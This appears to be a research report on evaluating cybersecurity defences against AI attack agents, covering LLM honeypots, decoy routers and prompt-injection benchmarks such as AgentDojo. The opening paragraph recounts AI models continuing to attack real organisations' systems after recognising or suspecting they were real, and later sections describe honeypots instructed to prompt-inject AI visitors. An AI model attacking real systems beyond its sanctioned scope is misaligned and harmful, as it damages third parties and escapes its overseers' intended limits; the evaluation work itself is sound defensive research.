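The most harmful false alarm occurs when an agent mistakes a real system for a simulation and keeps attacking it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how this happened in six of 141,006 evaluation runs. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but it did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed the year 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real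 and stopped. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison of the models. The false statement in the prompt probably made the evidence harder to accept (own reasoning). If an agent starts out 99% certain that it is in a simulation, evidence that is 20 times as likely on a real system as in a simulation still leaves it 83% certain (own arithmetic). Anthropic's later post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the environment to contain the models. Anthropic has since added explicit boundaries to the prompt, checks that the environment is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run.

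## Reading the three results together

Honeyval's main task measures how long an agent stays on a honeypot and whether it reports one. The two control tasks measure how well the honeypot serves harmless requests and how the agent performs against real applications. The controls can help explain the main task's results only if they use the same honeypot and agent as the main task.

### Keeping the tasks comparable

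Vero and colleagues keep an application's specification and goal the same in every task, and they choose each side's prompt and settings without regard to the task. The agent is always told that the application may be secure and may be a honeypot. The honeypot model is told that it is simulating a small web application, and its basic prompt mentions neither tests nor attackers. Neither side's instructions therefore reveal which task it is in.

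A small difference in the attacker's instructions between tasks could make the results incomparable. The attacker agent Rouxii, described in *Say Shibboleth*, identified far more honeypots when its prompt contained specific clues. If an evaluator left out the clues when measuring Rouxii's skill on real applications but included them in the main task, the evaluator would in effect be testing two different attackers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that in other evaluations, too, trivial changes to a prompt, a token budget or the program around a model can reverse a result.

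Tasks with identical instructions can still look different (own reasoning). An agent may notice that a real application responds much faster than a honeypot, and a honeypot model can often distinguish a customer's request from an attempt to break in.

### Attributing a change in the result

In this report's own notation, *M*(*a*, *h*) is the main-task result for attacker *a* and honeypot *h*, such as the mean number of requests or the detection rate. The attacker's skill, *s*(*a*), is its exploit success rate on the insecure implementations. The honeypot's fidelity, *q*(*h*), is its pass rate on the functional tests. Measuring *s* involves no honeypot and measuring *q* involves no attacker, so a fault in one cannot distort the other's score.

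If an evaluator replaces honeypot *h* with *h′* and keeps the same attacker, the difference *M*(*a*, *h′*) − *M*(*a*, *h*) comes from the honeypot or from chance. If both the honeypot and the attacker change, the evaluator needs another run to separate their effects. For example, the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash sent 56.9 requests to the Gemini 3 Flash honeypot, while Claude Code sent 115.6 to the GPT 5.4 Nano honeypot, a difference of 58.7. Claude Code also sent 82.7 requests to the Gemini 3 Flash honeypot, so changing the attacker first attributes 25.8 of the difference to the attacker and 32.9 to the honeypot. Changing the honeypot first attributes 23.1 to the attacker and 35.6 to the honeypot (own arithmetic). The two orders give similar results because changing the honeypot had a similar effect on both attackers, which is not always the case.

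Even if only one side changes, it may change in several ways at once. The table shows how the control results narrow down the explanations (own reasoning).

| What changed | Control result | Possible explanations for a change in *M*, besides chance |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot only | Pass rate changed | Accuracy on ordinary requests, or something that changed with it, such as speed |
| Honeypot only | Pass rate stayed the same | Speed, or responses to attacks, which the harmless tests do not cover |
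| Attacker only | Exploit success rate changed | Skill, or something that changed with it |
| Attacker only | Exploit success rate stayed the same | Persistence, suspicion or choice of tactics |
| Both | Any | Either side, until another run changes one at a time |

The levels of skill and fidelity also limit what an evaluator can conclude from a single pairing (own reasoning).

| | High fidelity | Low fidelity |
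|---|---|---|
| **High skill** | The result shows how a capable agent treats a honeypot that serves ordinary clients correctly | The result shows how a capable agent reacts to a faulty simulation, and the faults may explain a long run |
| **Low skill** | The result applies to weak attackers, and a capable one might detect the honeypot more often or stay longer | The result supports no general conclusion, and the evaluator should improve both sides and repeat the run |

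Any boundary between high and low is a judgement, but Claude Code against the Gemini 3 Flash honeypot clearly belongs in the top left cell, with an exploit success rate of 98.8% and a pass rate of 97.5%. The agent sent an average of 82.7 requests and reported a honeypot in only 4% of runs. This pairing is better evidence for honeypots that run on language models than Honeyval's overall averages, which include weaker attackers and less accurate honeypots.

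### Longer runs on less accurate models

As the pass rate falls from 97.5% to 71.2% across the five honeypot models, the mean number of requests rises from 70.4 to 90.9. A linear fit gives about 7.5 more requests for every ten-percentage-point drop in pass rate, with a correlation of −0.96 (calculated for this report). A developer who ranked the models only by number of requests would put GPT 5.4 Nano, the least accurate, first.

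Five models are too few to show that errors cause the longer runs. All four agents sent more requests to GPT 5.4 Nano than to Gemini 3 Flash, but the difference depends on the attacker, ranging from 3.9 requests for the ReAct agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 35.6 for the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash (own arithmetic).

A defender might still have good reason to choose GPT 5.4 Nano. The agents reported it as a honeypot in 21% of runs, not much more than the 16% for Gemini 3 Flash. Attacking it cost an average of 8.9 times as much as running it, compared with 2.1 times for Gemini 3 Flash. The pass rate rules out only the explanation that agents stayed longer because GPT 5.4 Nano followed the specification more accurately.

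### Changes to the honeypot's architecture

Vero and colleagues also tried three additions to their simple honeypot, each meant to save time or money:

- With history routing, a language model first judges whether a request depends on earlier ones. If it decides that the request does not, the honeypot model responds without seeing the history.
- With templates, a model decides whether one of several fixed responses fits the request. Otherwise the honeypot model writes a response as usual.
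- With a cache, the honeypot reuses responses from earlier experiments when the same request arrives again.

They tested each addition with Gemini 3 Flash and DiffusionGemma and also adapted two decoys from the Trapster framework. Gemini CLI was the attacker throughout, so the attacker's skill cannot explain the differences in the table.

| Honeypot | Pass rate | Detection rate | Median response time | Mean requests |
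|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, simple | 97% | 38% | 2.55 s | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, history routing | 61% | 66% | 8.79 s | 110.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, templates | 96% | 41% | 4.37 s | 80.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, cache | 81% | 59% | 2.45 s | 77.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, simple | 89% | 50% | 0.64 s | 82.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, history routing | 28% | 82% | 0.88 s | 130.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, templates | 59% | 51% | 0.54 s | 79.9 |
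| DiffusionGemma, cache | 81% | 79% | 0.24 s | 78.8 |
| Trapster, language model | 11% | 99% | 0.48 s | 44.1 |
| Trapster, fixed patterns | 6% | 97% | under 0.01 s | 46.8 |

When history routing was used with Gemini 3 Flash, the pass rate fell by 36 points and the detection rate rose by 28. Length rose from 82.6 to 110.1 requests, so history routing would look like an improvement if only length were measured. The increase in length is also the least certain of the three changes, at only 1.8 times its standard error, compared with almost six times for the increase in detection (own arithmetic).

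The honeypot also became more than three times slower, so slower responses, as well as lower accuracy, could explain the extra detections. With DiffusionGemma, history routing added only a quarter of a second to the median response time, but the pass rate fell sharply and the detection rate rose by 32 points. Lower accuracy is therefore the more likely cause (own reasoning).

It is difficult for the routing model to decide when the history is needed, because a request to read a shopping cart changes nothing, but the correct response depends on every earlier change to that cart. If the routing model wrongly leaves out the history, the honeypot model has to make up the cart's contents (own reasoning). *HydraPoT* (Saengtong, Janpuangtong and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in a Linux honeypot that divides commands between several programs and models. The test used pairs of commands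 in which the second depended on the first, and sent each command to a different part of the system. Without a shared record of the system's state, between 14.9% and 79.3% of the responses preserved the context, depending on which parts were involved. With the record, all of them did. A router can therefore save money without losing consistency if every model still receives the current state.

Xie and colleagues argue that evaluators should measure the resources an attacker uses before it reaches a confident decision, as well as the detection rate. This is a reason not to reject history routing on its detection rate alone. A honeypot that an agent recognises after 110 requests may use more of the attacker's resources than one that the agent abandons after 80 requests without recognising it. Vero and colleagues do not report the resources either side used in the history-routing runs, so readers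 cannot check whether this applies to those runs.

The template and cache results show that the pass rate alone does not predict detection. With templates, DiffusionGemma's pass rate fell by 30 points, but its detection rate and run length barely changed. With the cache, it responded faster and passed more often than with templates, but the agent reported it far more often. This may be because a stored response can contain an item or identifier from another run, which contradicts what the agent has just created. The prompt for choosing templates rules out responses with changing values, so a wrong template may fail a test without contradicting anything (own reasoning).

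Both cached honeypots scored 81% with no variation between repetitions, so they passed for 13 of the 16 applications every time (own arithmetic). They probably failed for the same three applications because the stored responses for those are wrong. If so, a developer could repair the cache by examining three sets of responses.

Trapster is normally used to run decoys and record visitors, not to imitate a particular API, so these results are weak evidence of how well it does its usual job. Vero and colleagues added the specification to its prompt, but the model receives only the path of each request and still could not choose the status code. A honeypot with a preset status code cannot respond correctly both when an item exists and when it does not (own reasoning). Trapster's language model gave it no clear advantage over the fixed patterns in either length or detection.

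Low fidelity can shorten a run as well as lengthen it. An agent may quickly recognize a decoy that gets almost everything wrong, like Trapster's, while one that is right more often, like the history-routed DiffusionGemma, gives the agent more to investigate (own reasoning).

### Instructions to manipulate AI visitors

A defender can also give a honeypot a new purpose by adding to its prompt. In one experiment, Vero and colleagues told the honeypot model that its visitor might be an AI agent and asked it to try prompt injection, which is putting instructions in a response in the hope that the agent will follow them. They wanted the agent to reveal its provider, its tools and the organisation behind it.

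On average, the pass rate fell from 84% to 62% and the detection rate rose from 24% to 50%. Results differ widely between models. Each cell gives the value without and with the instruction, averaged over the four agents.

| Honeypot model | Pass rate | Mean requests | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% → 23% | 70.4 → 10.6 | 16% → 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% → 78% | 71.7 → 28.9 | 30% → 64% |
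| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% → 76% | 77.7 → 44.5 | 21% → 57% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 76% → 69% | 81.7 → 74.9 | 33% → 38% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 71% → 65% | 90.9 → 86.6 | 21% → 19% |

Gemini 3 Flash accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the average pass rate. Without it, the average would fall only from 81% to 72% (own arithmetic). GPT 5.4 Nano lost six points of accuracy, and the agents treated it almost as before. A defender who read only the averages would badly underestimate the damage to Gemini 3 Flash and overestimate the damage to GPT 5.4 Nano.

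Vero and colleagues found that the models also inserted their manipulation into responses to harmless test requests. The functional tests can therefore reveal this fault before any attacker sees the honeypot. In the main task, attempts to manipulate the agents often failed and instead led them to recognise the honeypot.

The small change in GPT 5.4 Nano may mean that it manipulated only suspicious visitors, as a defender would want, or that it largely ignored the instruction. Counting its manipulation attempts in the logs would show which explanation is right (own reasoning).

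Checking the logs could also explain an odd result for the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash. Under this instruction, it sent the Gemini 3 Flash honeypot an average of 1.7 requests but reported a honeypot in only 66% of runs. If every run contained at least one request, the runs without a report averaged no more than about three (own arithmetic). In these runs, the agent may have given up or wrongly claimed success, or the manipulation may have worked.

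The other measures count against the instruction, but a defender who looked only at running costs would adopt it, because the average cost advantage rose from 3.5 to 4.6.

### Instructions to insist on being secure

The instruction to assure suspected attackers that the application is secure raised the mean detection rate from 24% to 45%, with increases in 19 of the 20 pairings of agent and honeypot model (own arithmetic). But the mean pass rate on the functional tests stayed at 84%, and no model's pass rate changed by more than two points.

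The functional tests miss the change because the instruction applies only when a visitor seems malicious, and harmless requests rarely give that impression. The instruction to manipulate AI visitors has a condition that is easier to meet, since almost any request could come from an AI agent (own reasoning). A developer who relied only on the pass rate would have approved a prompt that nearly doubled the detection rate.

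A further control could cover this gap (own reasoning). The evaluator would record the requests that agents send to the secure implementation, replace the identifiers and tokens in them with ones the honeypot had issued, send them to the honeypot and compare the two sets of responses. A real application would normally reject an invalid request with a short error, so a honeypot response that also included a statement that it was completely secure would stand out.

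The instruction also affected the attackers very differently. The table gives the mean number of requests over the five honeypot models (own arithmetic).

| Attacker agent | Exploit success rate | Requests without the instruction | Requests with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Gemini 3 Flash | 58.8% | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| ReAct, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| Gemini CLI | 88.8% | 85.3 | 100.7 |
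| Claude Code | 98.8% | 95.7 | 162.4 |

Claude Code accounts for about 70% of the overall increase, and the least skilled agent sent slightly fewer requests than before. A skilled agent may respond to a claim of security by trying more of the attacks it can carry out, but four agents are too few to establish a link with skill. With the Gemini 2.5 Flash honeypot, the same instruction added 14.9 requests for the ReAct agent on Gemini 3 Flash and 126.4 for Claude Code. An evaluator should report *M* separately for each attacker because the overall average of 101.9 is close to Gemini CLI's result but far below Claude Code's.

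### Whether the control results carry over

All of these interpretations assume that skill measured on real applications carries over to attacks on a honeypot, and that fidelity measured with harmless requests holds under attack. The second instruction experiment shows that the fidelity assumption can fail. Nobody can check the skill assumption directly, because no attack on a honeypot can succeed. The skill assumption rests on the tasks having the same specification, goal and prompt.

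A separate assumption is that the results apply outside Honeyval. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, calls this criterion validity, meaning that a score correlates with an outside measure of the same thing, such as performance in real use. Four features of Honeyval could make one or both assumptions false.

The applications are small. In the BAXBENCH paper, Vero and colleagues count 54 endpoints across 28 applications, with one to five in each, and Honeyval's 16 applications come from that set. Their small size affects the control tasks and the main task alike, so an evaluator can still compare them, but it limits how far the results apply to larger systems. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that benchmarks with a single goal can favour agents that do well in controlled conditions and then fail on realistic targets with many vulnerabilities.

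Other benchmarks also show large gaps between related tasks. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), models succeeded on about 70% of tests of security knowledge but only 20–40% of multi-step attack and defence exercises. Honeyval's control is closer to its main task than a knowledge test is to an attack, so the gap should be smaller (own reasoning). Honeypots would probably also do worse on larger applications. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that simulate environments, cites earlier work in which accuracy fell as the number of interdependent changes grew.

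The applications' source code is public, and Vero and colleagues have published Honeyval's real implementations, so a future model may have learned the implementations' flaws in training. Its exploit success rate on them would then rise without any improvement in how it attacks a honeypot, which lacks those flaws. This would weaken the link between the control and the main task even within Honeyval (own reasoning). The attacker models in the published results came out before Honeyval, so they are unlikely to have learned from its implementations. The review *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) lists such contamination among several reasons to treat security benchmarks as proxies for selected abilities, not as estimates of the risk in deployment.

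Both sides know the whole API. Vero and colleagues defend this by saying that they are modelling attacks on public or easily predictable interfaces, and that Gemini CLI exploited real flaws about as often when it had less information. This defence is convincing for this agent on small applications. An attacker facing a large, undocumented system would have much more to discover, and might leave before it reached the parts where a honeypot makes mistakes (own reasoning).

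No people take part in the attacks. Vero and colleagues acknowledge that expert humans might lead to different conclusions, but expect the setting to become more relevant as coding agents carry out more attacks. The difference between people and models has mattered in research on simulated customers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, describes a comparison of 31 language-model simulators with 451 real people over 165 tasks. Many of the simulators were too polite and forgiving, which made the tasks too easy. AI attackers may not share this fault, but an evaluator could check by having people attack the 16 honeypots and comparing their ranking of the honeypots with the agents' ranking (own reasoning).

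### Agreement with a live deployment

In support of their main result, Vero and colleagues cite *HoneyLLM*, in which Guan, Cao and Zhu describe a three-week live deployment that compared language-model honeypots with Cowrie. Sessions on the three honeypots with language models lasted 1.5 to 2 times as long as those on a honeypot that used only Cowrie. The ratio in Honeyval is about 2.6 (own arithmetic). In both studies, language models held attackers for longer than simple rules did, even though the services, models and attackers were different.

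The results differ, however, on how accuracy relates to session length. Guan and colleagues first tested six models on 50 recorded attacks and counted a session as a success only if every response was accurate and consistent. GPT-4o had the highest success rate, 90.2%, and also the longest sessions online. In Honeyval, the most accurate honeypot model had the shortest runs.

Guan and colleagues suggest that attackers run checks before they begin, and that GPT-4o passes more of them. An attacker that leaves after one failed check will stay longer on an accurate honeypot. Honeyval's agents may surrender only when they are sure the application is secure, so they have more reason to investigate a strange response (own reasoning). If this explanation is right, an evaluator cannot assume that a honeypot that keeps agents longer in Honeyval will also keep attackers longer on the internet.

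The live comparison also has weaknesses. Guan and colleagues filtered out scripted scans, which left about 9.8% of sessions for the honeypot running GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each language model handled one session at a time, and any other simultaneous sessions went to Cowrie. The Cowrie-only honeypot had no such limit, so its sessions may have come from a different mix of attackers (own reasoning). A stronger test would put several Honeyval honeypots online together, assign visitors to them at random and compare the resulting ranking with Honeyval's.

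### Generating new applications

Vero and colleagues suggest using the system in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* to extend Honeyval. First, a language model writes a specification and several models write programs for it. The system then writes functional tests and revises both the tests and the programs until at least one program passes all the tests.

Next, the system writes an attack program for each suspected flaw and tests it on two versions of a program, one with the flaw and one without. The system keeps the attack only if it works on the flawed version and fails on the other. Each attack program therefore has a positive and a negative control, and the process also produces the kind of paired implementations that Honeyval needs. For each new application, an evaluator would still have to supply a goal for the agent and a program that checks whether the agent reached it (own reasoning).

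Generating each application takes about two hours and costs just under $4 in model fees. A person then spends about 15 minutes checking it, whereas writing one by hand takes three hours. The researchers generated 40 new applications this way, and adding them all to Honeyval would make its success rates more precise. If each agent always succeeded or always failed on a given application, the 95% interval for the ReAct agent's success rate on Gemini 3 Flash would narrow from 35–79% to about 46–71%, assuming the same average (own arithmetic).

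To check the generated tests, the researchers ran them on programs written for the original BAXBENCH applications. The generated functional tests agreed with the experts' tests on 80.9% of the programs. Some of the disagreement came from the originals, which contained two faulty tests and two ambiguous specifications. These faults probably have little effect on Honeyval's scores. A test that always rejected a correct response would have failed Gemini 3 Flash in all five attempts at that application and limited its pass rate to 93.75%, but the model scored 97.5% (own arithmetic).

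The generated attacks found more than twice as many insecure programs as the experts' attacks did. In a manual check of 71 of them, the researchers found only one that was unsound. But the generated attacks missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' attacks found. An evaluator who needs a secure implementation should therefore run both sets of attacks on it (own reasoning).

Generated applications could favour the models that helped to create them. To check this, the researchers built 40 more applications with a different set of models. They found no systematic advantage, and the models ranked almost identically on both sets of applications. But they tested how well models write backends, not how well they simulate or attack them.

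New applications reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers, but the applications are still small, averaging only five endpoints each even in the hardest group. The revised version of Honeyval still uses the original 16 applications, so nobody has yet shown that its rankings of agents and honeypots would stay the same on new ones.

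## The same checks when a defence guards a real application

No attack on a Honeyval honeypot can succeed, so Vero and colleagues have to measure an attacker's skill on a separate application. When a defence guards a real application with a flaw, the attacker can succeed in the main task, so a fall in successful attacks is direct evidence about the defence. A count of zero successful attacks still needs controls, because the attacker may have been unable to exploit the flaw even without the defence, the program that judges the attack may be faulty, or the defence may be blocking everyone, including legitimate users.

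Roh and colleagues checked for all three problems in their test of a defence that diverts attackers to a copy of the application.

### Diverting an attacker to a copy

Before the application goes online, one AI agent reads its source code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems likely. A second agent uses the list to plan lures, such as decoy pages, fake endpoints and fake credentials. Roh and colleagues do not tell either agent which flaw the application has.

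A router, which is ordinary code without a language model, then tracks each client. It marks a client as suspect after a request that resembles an attack, or after several requests for pages that don't exist. It confirms the client as an attacker if the client uses a fake credential, opens a decoy or attacks one of the places on the list. The router then sends all new requests from that client to the copy. Unlike a honeypot in Honeyval, the copy is a real application with the same flaw, so an exploit can succeed there without harming the original.

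The study has three arms, or comparison groups. The first has no defence, and the second has the static defence just described. The third adds extra router rules and a language model that generates more lures after the router has confirmed an attacker. One of the extra rules intercepts the application's secret before it reaches the attacker.

Three experiments use these arms. In the first, Claude Opus 4.8 attacks the 40 critical tasks of CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known flaws in web applications. The second replaces Opus with ARTEX, an open-source attack framework that criminals and spies began using within weeks of its release. The third keeps ARTEX but moves to 20 new applications that were not used to design the defence. The attackers receive the application's address and eight acceptable goals, such as reading a secret file, but no information about the flaw.

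| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Static defence | Static defence with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 compromised | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 (31 valid runs) | 0 (39 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

### The undefended arm as the skill check

The runs without a defence are the positive control for the attacker. ARTEX compromised 15 of the 20 new applications in these runs, so a lack of skill can't explain why it compromised none of them behind the router. This control matches the main task more closely than Honeyval's does, because the attacker faces the same application with and without the defence.

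Roh and colleagues compare the arms with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks on which two arms had different outcomes. With ARTEX, 15 of the CVE-Bench tasks with valid runs in both arms had different outcomes, and all 15 favoured the static defence. If the defence made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either arm, and the chance of all 15 favouring the same arm would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁵, or about 0.00006. The figures were the same for the new tasks.

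If an attacker never succeeds against a defended application, that is much weaker evidence for the defence when the attacker rarely succeeds without it. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare, their decoy system, with four attackers on 15 CVE-Bench tasks. They counted a task as exploited if any of three attempts worked. None of the attackers exploited a real application behind AgentSnare, but this result is stronger evidence for some attackers than for others. The last column applies McNemar's test to each attacker, calculated for this report.

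| Attacker | Exploited without a defence | Exploited with AgentSnare | Chance of so one-sided a result if the defence did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.0002 |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.25 |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0.5 |

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 are strong evidence that AgentSnare works, but the result for MiniMax M3 adds almost none, because that attacker would have failed on most of the tasks anyway. In the same study, MiniMax M3 exploited three applications with a rival decoy and two without any defence, a difference that is probably due to chance.

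A defence's modest effect is easier to see when the attacker is skilled, but the average can hide which attackers were affected. In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) placed a decoy endpoint beside a vulnerable one and tested eight attack programs, each with two models and three runs per model. The attackers succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without the defence and 38 with it. Five of the eight prevented attacks came from two of the 16 pairings of program and model, both using DeepSeek-V4-Flash (own arithmetic). The decoy made no difference for most of the other pairings.

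### How much a zero allows

An attacker that fails 30 times might still succeed on the next attempt. Suppose each run has the same chance *r* of a compromise and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no compromise in *n* runs is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper end of the usual 95% interval is the value of *r* at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

*r* = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

Roh and colleagues calculate this for the 35 tasks on which the undefended ARTEX had succeeded, since a failure on the other tasks may only mean that they were too hard. The static arm has a valid run on 30 of the 35, 15 from each set. With *n* = 30, the formula gives 11.6%. A defence that let through one attack in nine would still stop all 30 attacks about 3% of the time (own arithmetic).

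Counting all 51 valid runs of the static arm lowers the upper end of the interval to 7.0%, but 20 of the 21 extra runs are on tasks that ARTEX failed to exploit even without a defence, and the other is on a task whose undefended run was invalid. An evaluator would need 72 runs with no successful exploit to bring the upper end below 5%, and 368 to bring it below 1% (own arithmetic).

The results also lack five tasks because four runs were invalid and one application could not be set up. Even if all five had ended in a compromise, the CVE-Bench result would still have fallen from 20 to five (own arithmetic).

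Comparing 11.6% with an undefended rate of 100% would also be wrong. ARTEX attacked each undefended application once, and some of its successes may have been lucky. A second undefended run on the same 30 tasks would probably produce fewer than 30 compromises (own reasoning).

### Failed exploits and moved exploits

A defence of this kind could work because its lures and delays stop the attacker from finding a working exploit, or because the attacker finds one but uses it on the copy. The count of compromised applications is zero in both cases, so Roh and colleagues also ran the benchmark's grader, which checks whether an attack worked, on the copy.

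| ARTEX's exploit worked on | No defence | Static defence | Static defence with additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real application, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| The copy, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | no copy | 14 | 21 |
| The real application, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| The copy, 20 new tasks | no copy | 12 | 14 |

ARTEX's exploit worked on the copy in 22 of the 30 tasks behind the 11.6% figure (own arithmetic). In those runs the attacker could still break the application, and the router kept the original safe. In the other eight, the attack failed on both, perhaps because of the lures, the delays or chance. Roh and colleagues found no significant difference between the arms in how often an exploit worked on either the original or the copy, but they point out that one run per task can't show that the rates are equal. They did not record what happened on the copy for Claude Opus 4.8.

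If most exploits still work, the defence depends on recognising the attacker in time. According to the router log, the static defence confirmed ARTEX as an attacker after a median of six requests on CVE-Bench and five on the new tasks, which took 20 to 27 seconds. In two of the 31 valid CVE-Bench runs, attack requests reached the real application before the router had confirmed the client as an attacker, but none of them worked.

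The log also shows that the defence's success depended on the attacker's habits. The agent that reads the source code had listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of its 39 CVE-Bench plans. It had missed the flaw in six of the 15 CVE-Bench tasks that ARTEX had exploited undefended and for which the static arm has a valid run. The router still caught ARTEX in all six, because ARTEX first touched a lure or attacked another listed place. The router might not catch an attacker that went straight to an unlisted flaw (own reasoning).

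### Checking the grader

If the grader had stopped working whenever the router was present, the defended arms would show zero compromises whatever the attacker did. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found problems that can distort performance estimates by up to 100% in relative terms, so a broken grader is a realistic concern.

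When Roh and colleagues built the 20 new tasks, they accepted a task only if the grader reported no success immediately after start-up and reported success after a reference exploit, which is a known working attack. The reference exploit had to work under the same technical restrictions as the attacker, so it confirms that the grader can detect a success and that the task is possible, which is not known for every task in ExploitGym.

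The second test used the full defended set-up, without an attacker, on 20 CVE-Bench tasks. The real application's grader had to reject an empty answer and the copy's secret, ignore a successful attack on the copy, and then accept the real application's secret. All 166 checks gave the expected result.

A start-up check also caught a fault on one application, where adding the lures made the copy's grader report a success before any attack. Without the check, that run could have counted in the defence's favour, as an exploit it had moved to the copy (own reasoning). Roh and colleagues tried the set-up four times, then left the task without a run in the static arm.

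### Ordinary visitors

A router that sent every visitor to the copy would also keep the real application safe, but would be useless to the owner. Roh and colleagues therefore ran a harmless crawler, a program that follows links, after each defended ARTEX run. The crawler used a separate connection so the router could not confuse it with the attacker. The router treated the crawler as normal in 115 of 117 runs, as suspect in two, and never as a confirmed attacker. Both suspect runs were on the same application, whose broken links led the crawler to many missing pages.

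This check corresponds to the false alarm rate for an attacker agent, except that here the defence might raise the false alarm. The test is fairly easy to pass because the crawler does not log in, search or upload files, and Roh and colleagues say that it does not represent those activities. A customer who uploads an unusual file is more likely than a program that only follows links to resemble an attacker (own reasoning). The router never moves a client back, so a customer wrongly confirmed as an attacker would keep using a fake application.

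The defence also has to leave the application unchanged. Roh and colleagues accepted a set of lures only if the application behaved as before when they requested up to 20 existing paths, and if the real application did not use any of the decoy paths. These checks cover part of what a functional test suite would, though 20 paths may not include everything that customers do.

AgentTrap places its decoy endpoints outside the application's normal workflows to keep ordinary users away from them. It leaves to future work any measurement of the effect on legitimate users, so its results can't show how well this works.

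### Invalid runs and shared memory

An attacker that looks up a published exploit does not show the skill the test is meant to measure. For the ARTEX experiments, Roh and colleagues excluded any run in which the attacker tried to contact sites with exploits or security advisories, used a web search tool, read files from another run, issued commands to the system running the test, or passed the work to an outside agent.

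Excluding runs can distort a result if the excluded runs differ from the rest. Seven CVE-Bench runs in the static arm were invalid, all because ARTEX used a web tool. None of the 58 recorded runs in that arm compromised the real application, and the number of successes is zero with or without the seven invalid runs. In the undefended arm, the exclusion rule removed one successful run.

The program that looked for violations needed checking too. It produced false alarms during the third experiment, and Roh and colleagues changed it twice. They then froze it and scored every run again, which changed one verdict.

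The rules missed a different leak, which came from a database that all ARTEX runs shared. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, ARTEX's tools returned notes from other tasks, and in 22 runs the notes came from an earlier attack on the same flaw. These notes could help the attacker or mislead it, for example by repeating a fake credential. When Roh and colleagues removed the affected tasks, the static defence still did better on all 13 remaining CVE-Bench tasks where outcomes differed and on all 11 new ones. Using a fresh copy of ARTEX for each run would have prevented the leak.

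### What the comparison leaves open

Roh and colleagues kept one run per task and arm, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. The difference in compromises is large enough that this probably doesn't change the main finding, but it matters more for smaller differences. For example, on the 51 tasks with valid runs in both defended arms, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine 10 times with the static defence and 17 times with the additions, a difference that could be due to chance.

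The researchers used the experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 as a development set to design the defence. The agent that planned the lures had notes on how Opus attacked these same tasks, and the planning agents also ran on Opus. The fall from 26 compromises to five may therefore overstate how well the defence would work against an unfamiliar attacker. The ARTEX experiments are better evidence of that, and the defence did at least as well in them.

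The most important missing arm is one that blocks a client as soon as the router confirms it. Roh and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that diversion is better than blocking. A blocking arm might also have zero compromises, in which case the copy would be worth running only for what the defender learns from watching the attack (own reasoning).

The router's task was also easier than it would be on the internet. All of the attacker's requests arrived through one connection, so the router never had to identify which requests came from the same client. Real attackers can change their address and start again as an unknown visitor.

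### Harmless tasks in tests of agent defences

The same problem arises when the AI agent is the one under attack, through prompt injections hidden in the emails and web pages it reads. A defence can easily achieve perfect security by making the agent refuse to do anything. The agent will then never send money to an attacker, but it also can't do tasks the user needs, such as paying bills.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports three measures. The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, such as online banking and an office workspace, and 629 cases that pair a user task with an attacker's goal.

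- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite an attack, with no harmful side effects.
- The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker reaches its goal.

Programs check the outcomes by inspecting the simulated accounts and inboxes. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using language models as judges because an attack that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

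The first measure also identifies agents that are safe only because they are incapable. Debenedetti and colleagues found that weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even after accepting the attacker's instructions. Evaluators can use AgentDojo to check whether an agent is capable of the attacker's task by giving it that task as an ordinary request, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes.

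*CT0* (2026), a paper on AI models for cybersecurity, shows that a guard can reduce attacks but also keep an agent from completing harmless tasks. On a sample of AgentDojo tasks, an unguarded agent completed 23 of 32 harmless tasks and carried out the attacker's goal in 16 of 64 cases. One guard reduced the successful attacks to four but also cut the completed harmless tasks to 13. With another guard, two attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 harmless tasks. The two guards would look about equally good if only the successful attacks were counted.

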